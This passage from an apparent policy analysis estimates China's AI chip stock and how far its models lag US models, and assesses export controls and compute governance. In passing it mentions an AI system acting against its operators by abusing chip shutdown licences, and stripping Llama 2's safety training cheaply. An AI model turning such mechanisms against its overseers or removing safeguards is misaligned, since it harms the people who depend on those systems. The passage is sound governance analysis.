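H20s make up almost half of the legal imports. Chinese chips add up to 904,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei made 701,000 of these, and Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, was second with about 70,000.

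The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are the sums of the four low ends and of the four high ends, so it covers the case in which every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million is more reasonable.

Using other published estimates changes the total only moderately. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 raises it to about 3.0 million, and the low end of King's range for rentals lowers it to 2.5 million. Chinese chips also perform below their ratings. If all of them fell as far short as DeepSeek found the Ascend 910C did, the total would fall by another 200,000.

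A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute China needs to train and serve its models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only after finishing, so the agreement is some evidence for the figure, though not strong evidence. The demand estimate depends on guesses, such as that Chinese businesses use AI models at about 40% of the American rate, and companies in both countries disclose very little about this.

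A Chinese official's speech, which a reader posted under the first article, put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers, so the official figure is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if it uses 16-bit numbers, or 0.8 million if it uses 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit result is fairly close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

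### Why published shares range from 5% to 14%

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute. In October it estimated that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total implies 14%. These numbers look contradictory, but they mostly count different things:

| What the total includes | H100e | Share of the world's 20 million |
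|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Also other Chinese makers' chips | 1.36 million | 6.8% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14.2% |

The first row matches the method of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. The third row is close to the 10% estimate, which counts chips by location, whoever owns them. The two figures may be close partly by luck, since Epoch AI worked from customs records and domestic production, while ChinaTalk added up sales and simulated smuggling.

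The 14% is the most useful share for judging who can train a frontier model, because a developer can train on rented chips. But it covers a whole country. OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, well over half of what all Chinese companies combined could use. Chinese companies also divide their chips among more developers and need some of those chips for recommending videos and products.

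China's share of the world's AI computing power probably fell in 2026. Huawei's output for the year and the licensed H200s add slightly less than a million H100e to the 1.8 million already in the country. Even if smugglers matched their 2025 total and the smaller Chinese chipmakers doubled their stock, China would end the year with about 3.5 million. Nvidia's output alone raises the world total from 20 million to 43 million, so China's share would be about 8%, down from 9%. To keep its share at 14% when owned and rented compute are counted together, rentals would have to grow two and a half times. Growth that large is possible, since nobody has published a count for 2026, but many of those rentals will need licences from February 2027.

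### Measuring the lag

The lag is usually the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Any single test soon becomes too easy to measure this well, so researchers combine many. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model gets more credit for solving problems that other models fail.

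Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a similar method. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. V4 scored 800 on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260:

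10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied a lag of only two months. The difference comes mostly from which tests each side used. On three mathematics tests, V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. It did much worse on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
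|---|---|---|
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive, hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

The Decoder, a technology news site, warned that CAISI probably has a political agenda and noted that an independent index showed a steady gap, while CAISI found a widening one. The warning is fair, especially for PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and V4 did as badly on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an outside foundation. The two-month lag is less credible than CAISI's finding.

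CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and officials had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 upset these estimates in July 2026. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as writing that the lag was now close to "a matter of weeks".

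How K3 compares with American models depends on the task. People who compared web pages built by different models rated K3 above every other model, The Decoder reported. It led Claude Fable 5 by 48 points, which on the usual scale for such rankings means people would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. But on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

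K3 was also well behind in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, reports that K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser engine. The best American models managed this in 20 attempts on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

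In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 was about one and a half months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index. But agent tasks and short programming problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58% of that index. The commentator also applied Epoch AI's method to early results and estimated K3's ECI score at 155.5, which put it four and a half to five and a half months behind. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the lag at at least four months and most likely six.

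| Measured by | Chinese models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's method | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4 or more, probably 6 |

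Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. It has about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as K3, and it beat K3 on many benchmarks. On FrontierSWE, a test of large software projects, it ranked second to Claude Fable 5, according to KrASIA, a business news site. These results are for programming, which Z.ai has focused on, so they don't show how far the model lags overall. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the estimates for K3, which may have lengthened the lag again.

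Some reports give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These percentages are hard to interpret, because two models that score above 95% on an easy test can be far apart on a hard one.

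### Fewer months, but the same distance

The lag in months has probably shrunk. Epoch AI has found an average lag of four months since January 2026 between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Britain's AI Security Institute saw a similar change, from a lag of 6–10 months in early 2025 to one of 4–7 months.

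The gap in capability hardly changed. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI score of 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145, a gap of about nine points. Since January 2026, closed models have led open-weight models by an average of eight points. At their earlier rate of 14 points a year, the best models would take seven months to gain eight points. Gaining them in four months means a rate of 24 points a year. American models seem to have improved faster in 2026, so each month of lag now represents a larger difference in capability.

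*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models have caught up twice as fast in each new era. But it measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era. The leading companies have usually released better models by then, so the catch-up time can keep halving without open models getting any closer to the frontier.

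### Why benchmarks may understate the gap

Developers know what is in the public benchmarks and can train for them. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. Z.ai has a particular reason to care about rankings because they affect its share price. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for K3, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, few tested mathematics, and none tested hacking.

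Comparing release dates also makes Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than they are. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic usually spend months testing theirs. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got the model in April, and the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June. A lag measured from the public release therefore leaves out about three and a half months in which Anthropic could already use such a model for its own research.

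The future lag may be longer than the lag measured from past releases. A projection by scaling01 has Chinese models matching Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its April 2026 release. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone suggest a lag of just under nine months. These projections assume that the trends continue, and they rely on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

Benchmarks are also a poor guide to how many people a developer can serve. GLM-5.3 generated 170 million tokens on one set of tests, compared with a median of 72 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. A model that needs more tokens needs more chips per user, which matters more to a developer that is short of chips.

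On the other hand, CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards before testing their hacking skills, so the public versions are less useful for hacking than the scores suggest. K3's overall hacking score also rests on a single benchmark. On balance, the true lag is probably longer than four months, and six to nine months is a reasonable guess for general ability.

### How developers make up for missing compute

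Chinese developers have reached this position with small training runs. Epoch AI's data include estimates of the compute behind some models:

| Model | Release | Training compute, in operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
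| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |

DeepSeek-R1 used a fifth as much compute as GPT-4 and was much better. It matched Grok 3 with about one ninetieth of the compute, though xAI's inefficiency explains this as much as DeepSeek's skill does. GPT-5 is a better comparison for Qwen3, and it used about 14 times as much compute as Qwen3 did. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

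Much of this progress comes from better algorithms. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why such progress helps followers without removing the leaders' advantage. They describe an access effect, in which more efficient training lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which developers with the most compute can use the same improvements to reach a higher level.

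Suppose a leader has enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁷ operations and a follower has enough for 10²⁶. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years the follower's run is equivalent to 9 × 10²⁶ operations with the original algorithms, almost enough to match the leader's original model. By then, the leader's run is equivalent to 9 × 10²⁷, so the leader still has ten times as much effective computing power and will probably discover any new capability first.

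This requires the follower to learn the improvements easily, from published papers, open-weight models or researchers who change jobs. According to Interconnects, American data companies also sell Chinese developers training tasks for reinforcement learning, probably including many of the ones American developers use.

Better algorithms and larger final training runs could together explain the short lag. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a fivefold shortage causes a delay of 21 months. If Chinese developers also get a threefold yearly gain from algorithms without finding the improvements themselves, the delay falls to about ten months. If they then put 22.6% of their research compute into final runs, as MiniMax did, while American developers put in 9.6%, as OpenAI did, the delay falls to less than five months. This explanation is possible, but other assumptions would also fit the measured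 lag.

### How much does distillation matter?

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, takes less compute and fewer experts because the stronger model has already done the hard work of finding the answers. The model being trained learns more if its training data also includes the reasoning behind each answer. American companies hide most of their models' reasoning, but researchers have found simple ways to extract it.

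Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced large-scale distillation to Chinese companies, and the White House made the same accusation against Moonshot in July. Distillation would fit K3's uneven results, since imitation works best where a developer can collect many good examples. But training for particular benchmarks would produce the same pattern, as would Z.ai's decision to concentrate on programming.

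Interconnects doubts that distillation is the main explanation. Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, using more tasks and more compute. Copying another model's answers doesn't give a developer the software needed to run thousands of these tasks at once. This is a good argument about GLM-5.3, but it doesn't establish how much GLM's earlier versions had learned from American models.

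The scaling01 essay finds that Chinese developers' scores on Artificial Analysis's index have risen faster than American developers' since roughly August to October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could the fact that catching up is usually easier than leading. The essay also looked closely only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. A better test may come in 2027 if American companies block most distillation. If Chinese progress then slows in every subject while compute stays the same, distillation mattered a lot.

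### Is compute what holds Chinese developers back?

Chinese developers themselves say that a shortage of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could spend enormous amounts on research. Blaming a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for being behind, but it also contradicts Beijing's message that China can manage without American technology, so executives had some reason not to do it.

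Some Chinese companies have had to ration their services. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it lacked servers. This is weaker evidence, since American companies are also short of chips.

Chinese companies' chip purchases are more convincing evidence that they don't have enough compute. The price of H200 servers in mainland China rose much faster than the global shortage could explain, and the largest companies ordered millions of workstation cards that are far worse for training than Nvidia's best chips.

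In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical traces of them before release. The official did not publish any evidence. Moonshot faces a similar accusation over chips in Thailand. Chinese companies certainly had access to some Blackwells, but it is unclear how much of any particular model's training ran on them.

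If these reports are true, they support both sides of the argument. Developers that go to such trouble to get Blackwells must find the permitted chips inadequate. But the lag was then measured in developers that had partly evaded the controls, and it would probably be longer for a developer that had only legal American chips and Huawei's.

### Money, talent and data

Lack of money explains part of the gap for smaller developers. Z.ai spent a small fraction of what OpenAI did on research compute, and removing every export control would not have closed that difference in spending. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out government funding and what large companies spend from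 their own profits.

A lack of money is a poor explanation for why models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent lag, because these companies have tens of billions of dollars to spend on chips. A developer's funds also depend partly on compute, since a developer without enough chips to serve customers earns less and has less to show investors. But Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in the half year after its shares began trading, so a successful Chinese developer can now raise a good deal of money.

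Talent helps explain why the lag is short. Z.ai recruits from Tsinghua University, home to many of China's best computer scientists, and according to Interconnects, the company probably uses its compute far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. Fewer researchers are also leaving for the United States, where the Stanford index reports that the inflow of AI talent has dropped by 89%.

Data could matter in ways outsiders can't easily see. American companies have many more paying business customers, and they learn where their models fail from the problems those customers have. Chinese developers can buy training tasks but not this experience. Faster releases may partly make up for the difference, because users find faults sooner.

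Plenty of compute doesn't guarantee a good model, as Meta's struggle to catch up showed, and neither does freedom from export controls. Mistral, which isn't under export controls, released Medium 3 in May 2025. Its ECI score was 135, seven points below that of the same month's version of DeepSeek-R1, whose developer is under them. The comparison is a little unfair to Mistral because Medium 3 wasn't a reasoning model.

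### How much of the lag comes from export controls?

Measuring the effect of export controls requires estimating how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy Nvidia's best chips since October 2022. Comparing American and Chinese models doesn't provide that estimate, because the countries differ in much more than access to chips.

It is hard to tell from the history of the lag what effect the controls have had. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, and the rules have changed almost every year since. A steady gap could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they stopped Chinese developers from catching up.

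For a rough estimate, suppose that compute grows 2.5× a year and that algorithms improve threefold a year, with those improvements spreading freely. If Chinese companies would have had twice as much compute without the controls, their lag would be about four months shorter. With four times as much, it would be about eight months shorter. The controls could therefore account for most of the present lag. They could also account for much less if Chinese companies would have spent little more on chips, or if the global shortage had kept them from getting the extra ones.

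A proper study would need monthly figures for each Chinese developer's compute, including smuggled and rented chips, and results from testing all their models on private problems. It could then compare developers before and after a rule that affected some of them more than others.

The rule on foreign data centres offers a chance to test how much compute limits Chinese AI companies. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models mostly in Southeast Asia, while DeepSeek had long trained at home. If compute is the main constraint and the rule works, Alibaba and ByteDance should fall behind DeepSeek during 2027. The result would be hard to interpret if Beijing gave the two companies priority for Huawei's chips or released the H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong. If they kept pace without such help, then either compute mattered less than their executives say or they found another way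 to rent it.

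## What the evidence means for governing AI through computing power

Export controls on chips are one form of compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring or controlling access to computing power. A government could also use its control over chips to learn who is training large models, to make developers meet safety conditions, or to check that another country is keeping an agreement. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach.

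Training an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and chips. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and governments can't easily measure or restrict what researchers know. Chips are easier to govern, for four reasons. Large clusters of them are detectable, because they fill big buildings and use a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. They are quantifiable, because people can count them and measure their speed. And very few firms make them.

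### How the four properties have held up

Large clusters are still easy to find. Epoch AI could estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger site partly from satellite images. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal who is using it. Chinese developers rented chips in Johor in commercial buildings that nobody had hidden, yet King's estimates of how much compute such developers rent range from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents.

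*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. It estimates that investigators could also trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a good record for a young industry, but a million chips is enough to build several clusters for training frontier models.

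Excludability, the ability to keep people from using chips, has held up only in part. Nvidia can refuse an order, and the tripling of H200 server prices in mainland China suggests that many buyers there can't get the servers they want. But once a server reaches a broker in Shenzhen, the broker decides who uses it. The power to exclude belongs to whoever has the chip, so the US government benefits from it only when the holder is subject to American law or wants more chips.

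Individual chips are easy to measure, but a country's total computing power is not. Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 14%. Chip measurements are also becoming a less reliable guide to what a developer can do, because algorithms keep getting more efficient.

The chip industry's concentration has held up best, since TSMC still makes nearly all the leading chips and Huawei's output remains small. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues note that each dual-use good on the international control list for nuclear technology has between six and 59 manufacturers.

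Concentration also gives the main supplier political weight. At a Senate hearing in December, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight an earlier chip bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### How much leakage each aim can tolerate

People support chip controls for different reasons, and a leak can defeat one aim while barely affecting another. The table assumes a leak of 300,000 H100e, a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling up to the end of 2025.

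| Aim | What a leak of 300,000 H100e could do |
|---|---|
| Slow a rival state | Bring China forward by a little over a month |
| Keep dangerous capability from small actors | Supply 300 groups with 1,000 chips each |
| Buy time for safety work | Use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead |
| Make an agreement verifiable | Equip a secret cluster larger than GPT-6 Astra's |

Export controls can tolerate the most leakage when their aim is to slow a rival state. Adding 300,000 H100e to the 2.8 million that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025 raises the total by 11%, which the delay formula equates to 1.3 months of growth at 2.5× a year. This assumes that the chips are spread across the country. A single developer that got all of them could repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in two and a half months, so a government trying to slow a rival should worry more about one large diversion than about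 a hundred small ones.

Small actors need so few chips that no realistic control could stop all of them from getting enough. Smugglers have already filled single orders of more than 2,000 chips. Small actors can't afford to train frontier models, but the cost of reaching a given capability falls every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute, that cost falls about 4.5-fold a year. GPT-6 Astra's cluster had the computing power of 250,000 H100s, so a group that can afford 1,000 H100s today, for about $25 million, could afford to train a model of the same quality in a little under four years.

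Some dangerous models may not need a large cluster to train. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A thousand H100s could do that much arithmetic in two or three days. Rules aimed at frontier clusters would not cover a harmful biological model trained with that little computing power.

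How much time a leading developer has for safety work depends on its lead over the next developer. If American companies are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, they could in principle use some of those months for testing and still be first. But their closest rivals are mostly other American companies, and export controls don't give OpenAI, Anthropic or Google a lead over one another. The controls also don't slow the world's total training much while chips are scarce. A lead over China therefore provides time for safety work only if the American companies agree to use it that way or their government makes them.

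An agreement between states can withstand only a little chip leakage, and how much depends on what the agreement forbids. If it banned only training runs as large as GPT-6 Astra's, a cheat would need a few hundred thousand hidden H100s to finish one in about three months. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0 run, 10,000 hidden H100s would be enough to exceed it in about two weeks. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a site with 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that inspectors couldn't be fully confident that none existed.

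### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The most discussed way to close the gaps is to make chips report where they are. In the version based on signal delay, a server in a known place sends a challenge to a chip, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers in one millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Johor. Smugglers can't make a chip seem closer than it is, because they can only delay its reply.

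*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports a demonstration of location verification on Nvidia H100s. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is more than enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

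Such a check would have made the alleged Supermicro scheme much harder, because the dummy servers shown to inspectors couldn't have signed a reply. It wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, since a chip they rent in Johor is at the location listed in its paperwork. A smuggled chip can also fail to reply. Investigators would then know that something was wrong, but not where the chip was, and some honest customers' chips will also fail to reply because they are broken or unplugged.

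The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of check on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, Senate negotiators planned to add the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

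Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and had not backed the bills before, gave the last approval on 3 December (Politico's report, via Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The final text was not yet public on 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

The Chip Security Act may turn out weaker than its supporters expect. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) examines the version the House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and the department could choose periodic inspections instead of location checks. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspections must come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can, because otherwise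 the owner could hide violations beforehand. This is a good objection, but the department could meet it in its regulations. The requirement also covers only chips exported or transferred after it takes effect, so it would not help find the hundreds of thousands already in China.

The industry's main objection was that the checks might not work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the checks (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

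Nvidia itself has since weakened the objection by announcing, on 30 November, that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs (neoclouds) would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. It gave no date for the new requirement. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is roughly 2% of the chips Nvidia makes in a year. For customers, the requirement mostly means delay and paperwork. A sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia now face "an entirely new layer of compliance", though his company will use the tool if it helps them get chips.

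Nvidia still opposes any feature that would let someone switch a chip off remotely. It argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Sastry and colleagues warn that if chips stop working when their digital licence expires, criminals, or even an AI system acting against its operators, could use that mechanism to shut down computers that people depend on. A location check is much less dangerous because it only reports where the chip is, and customers know it is there.

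Chinese officials have also objected to tracking, warning Nvidia not to build it into chips and raising the possibility of backdoors, Vietnam Star reports. Beijing can tell companies not to buy the chips, as it did with the H20, but a Chinese boycott is hardly a drawback for a government that wants to keep the chips out of China. The objection matters more in countries such as India or Brazil, where buyers may also dislike hardware that sends data to an American company and might one day be able to buy Chinese chips instead.

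The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, replies that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling. This is plausible for sales to Malaysia or the Gulf, but it doesn't support selling to China, because US officials already know where those chips are going.

### Customer checks, reporting and inspectors

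Cloud companies could find out who their large customers are, much as banks do. This would catch a Chinese developer renting chips in a permitted country, which location checks miss. Sastry and colleagues think a provider could identify the relevant customers from information it already has, such as the type of chips, the hours used and how the chips are linked.

A US executive order in October 2023 proposed identity checks for foreign customers who rented enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The paper estimates that this much compute would cost at least $100 million, and its assumptions about speed and hourly rates give about $520 million. At those prices, no private individual and very few startups would have had to prove who they were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

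The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad has indirectly brought back customer checks, because operators must know whom they serve to tell whether they need a licence. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). During a shortage, the threat of withholding chips is powerful. The lists also give Nvidia a detailed view of its customers' businesses, including those of cloud firms that may want to buy from its competitors.

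Customer checks fail when the customer lies convincingly, and a cloud company has a financial reason not to check carefully. Sastry and colleagues therefore want a regulator to decide who gets access and the cloud company only to carry out the decision. Customers object that monitoring could expose trade secrets. That problem is manageable if the cloud company checks identities and amounts of compute, but much harder if it has to look at what the customer is running.

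Governments could also require developers to report large training runs. The same executive order required this for runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Reporting takes little effort, since a developer knows how many chips it used and for how long. Governments would learn which companies were training at the frontier before their models came out. But reporting works only for developers that are honest or that an outsider can check, and a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. GPT-6 Astra's run was about 16 times the general limit, while DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and LongCat-2.0 were all at or below a tenth of it. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

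Hiring more inspectors would be the most conventional measure and possibly the best value, since BIS spends little on enforcement compared with the value of a single large smuggling case. Inspectors can count servers, open them, and ask a company with no customers why it needs 10,000 GPUs. C4ADS also calls for checks on users after the sale and closer coordination with governments in the region. American officials need that coordination because they can't enter a warehouse in Malaysia without permission.

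Informants could help expose chip smuggling in places inspectors can't go. Moving thousands of servers takes drivers, warehouse staff and accountants, any of whom could report it. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

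The US government is divided on how much further to restrict chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)), while Congress was preparing three more bills.

### When a model's weights are public

None of these tools helps once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. At one byte per parameter, a published model the size of Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s. Users could also run it on chips that no rule covers.

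People can also remove a model's built-in safeguards once it is published. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. The altered model answered most of the harmful requests it received.

Small actors can get a capable model much sooner by downloading published weights than by training their own. The group with $25 million in the earlier example would need almost four years to train an equivalent of a frontier model, but it could download one after about four months, the recent average lag of the best open-weight models behind the frontier. A small group that wants a capable model therefore has no reason to smuggle chips.

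Supporters of compute governance argue that governments should act during training, when a model still depends on a large cluster and nobody else has a copy. For example, a licence for the chips could require tests before the model is released. Access to chips also limits how widely someone can use a published model. A criminal group might run one copy, but a state that wanted to run a million at once would need a great many chips.

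Another reply is that chip controls slow progress in the best open-weight models, because most of them come from Chinese developers. If the controls delay those developers by six months, everyone who relies on their models waits six months too. This holds only as long as the companies with the most compute keep their own best models closed, which no export rule requires.

### Displacement, leverage and retaliation

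Controls can also push training to places with less oversight, as when Alibaba and ByteDance moved more of their training to Southeast Asia. A developer that rents computing power from Amazon in Virginia is easier to monitor than one that rents it through two shell companies in Johor. The usual response is to extend the controls there, as Washington did in November. Each extension covers more countries that never agreed to the policy and gives the same few officials more companies to check.

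A second criticism is that controls weaken the United States' bargaining position by driving China to build its own chip industry. Access to chips is one of the few things the United States can offer if it ever wants China to accept limits on dangerous AI, and the offer is worth less each year as that industry grows. But the United States can offer to lift controls only if it has imposed them, and China's request for looser memory controls in 2025 shows that it wants relief. With Huawei so far behind, the offer should stay valuable for several years.

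Inflexibility may be the greater danger to this leverage. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, Faisal reports. A president could not offer Blackwells in exchange for anything during the ban.

China can also retaliate, and its 2025 rare-earth restrictions showed that retaliation can work against a particular measure. When senators moved to add the three bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

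Allies would bear some of the cost. The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give their governments 150 days to adopt matching rules. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. Negotiators have already softened the bill to let ASML service restricted machines with American permission.

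Supporters of the controls answer that China would pursue self-sufficiency and use its hold on rare earths whatever Washington did about chips. The claim about self-sufficiency is well supported, since Beijing planned to make its own chips before the controls began. The claim about rare earths is doubtful, because China's 2025 restrictions on exporting them followed an American measure so closely.

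### Checking an agreement between states

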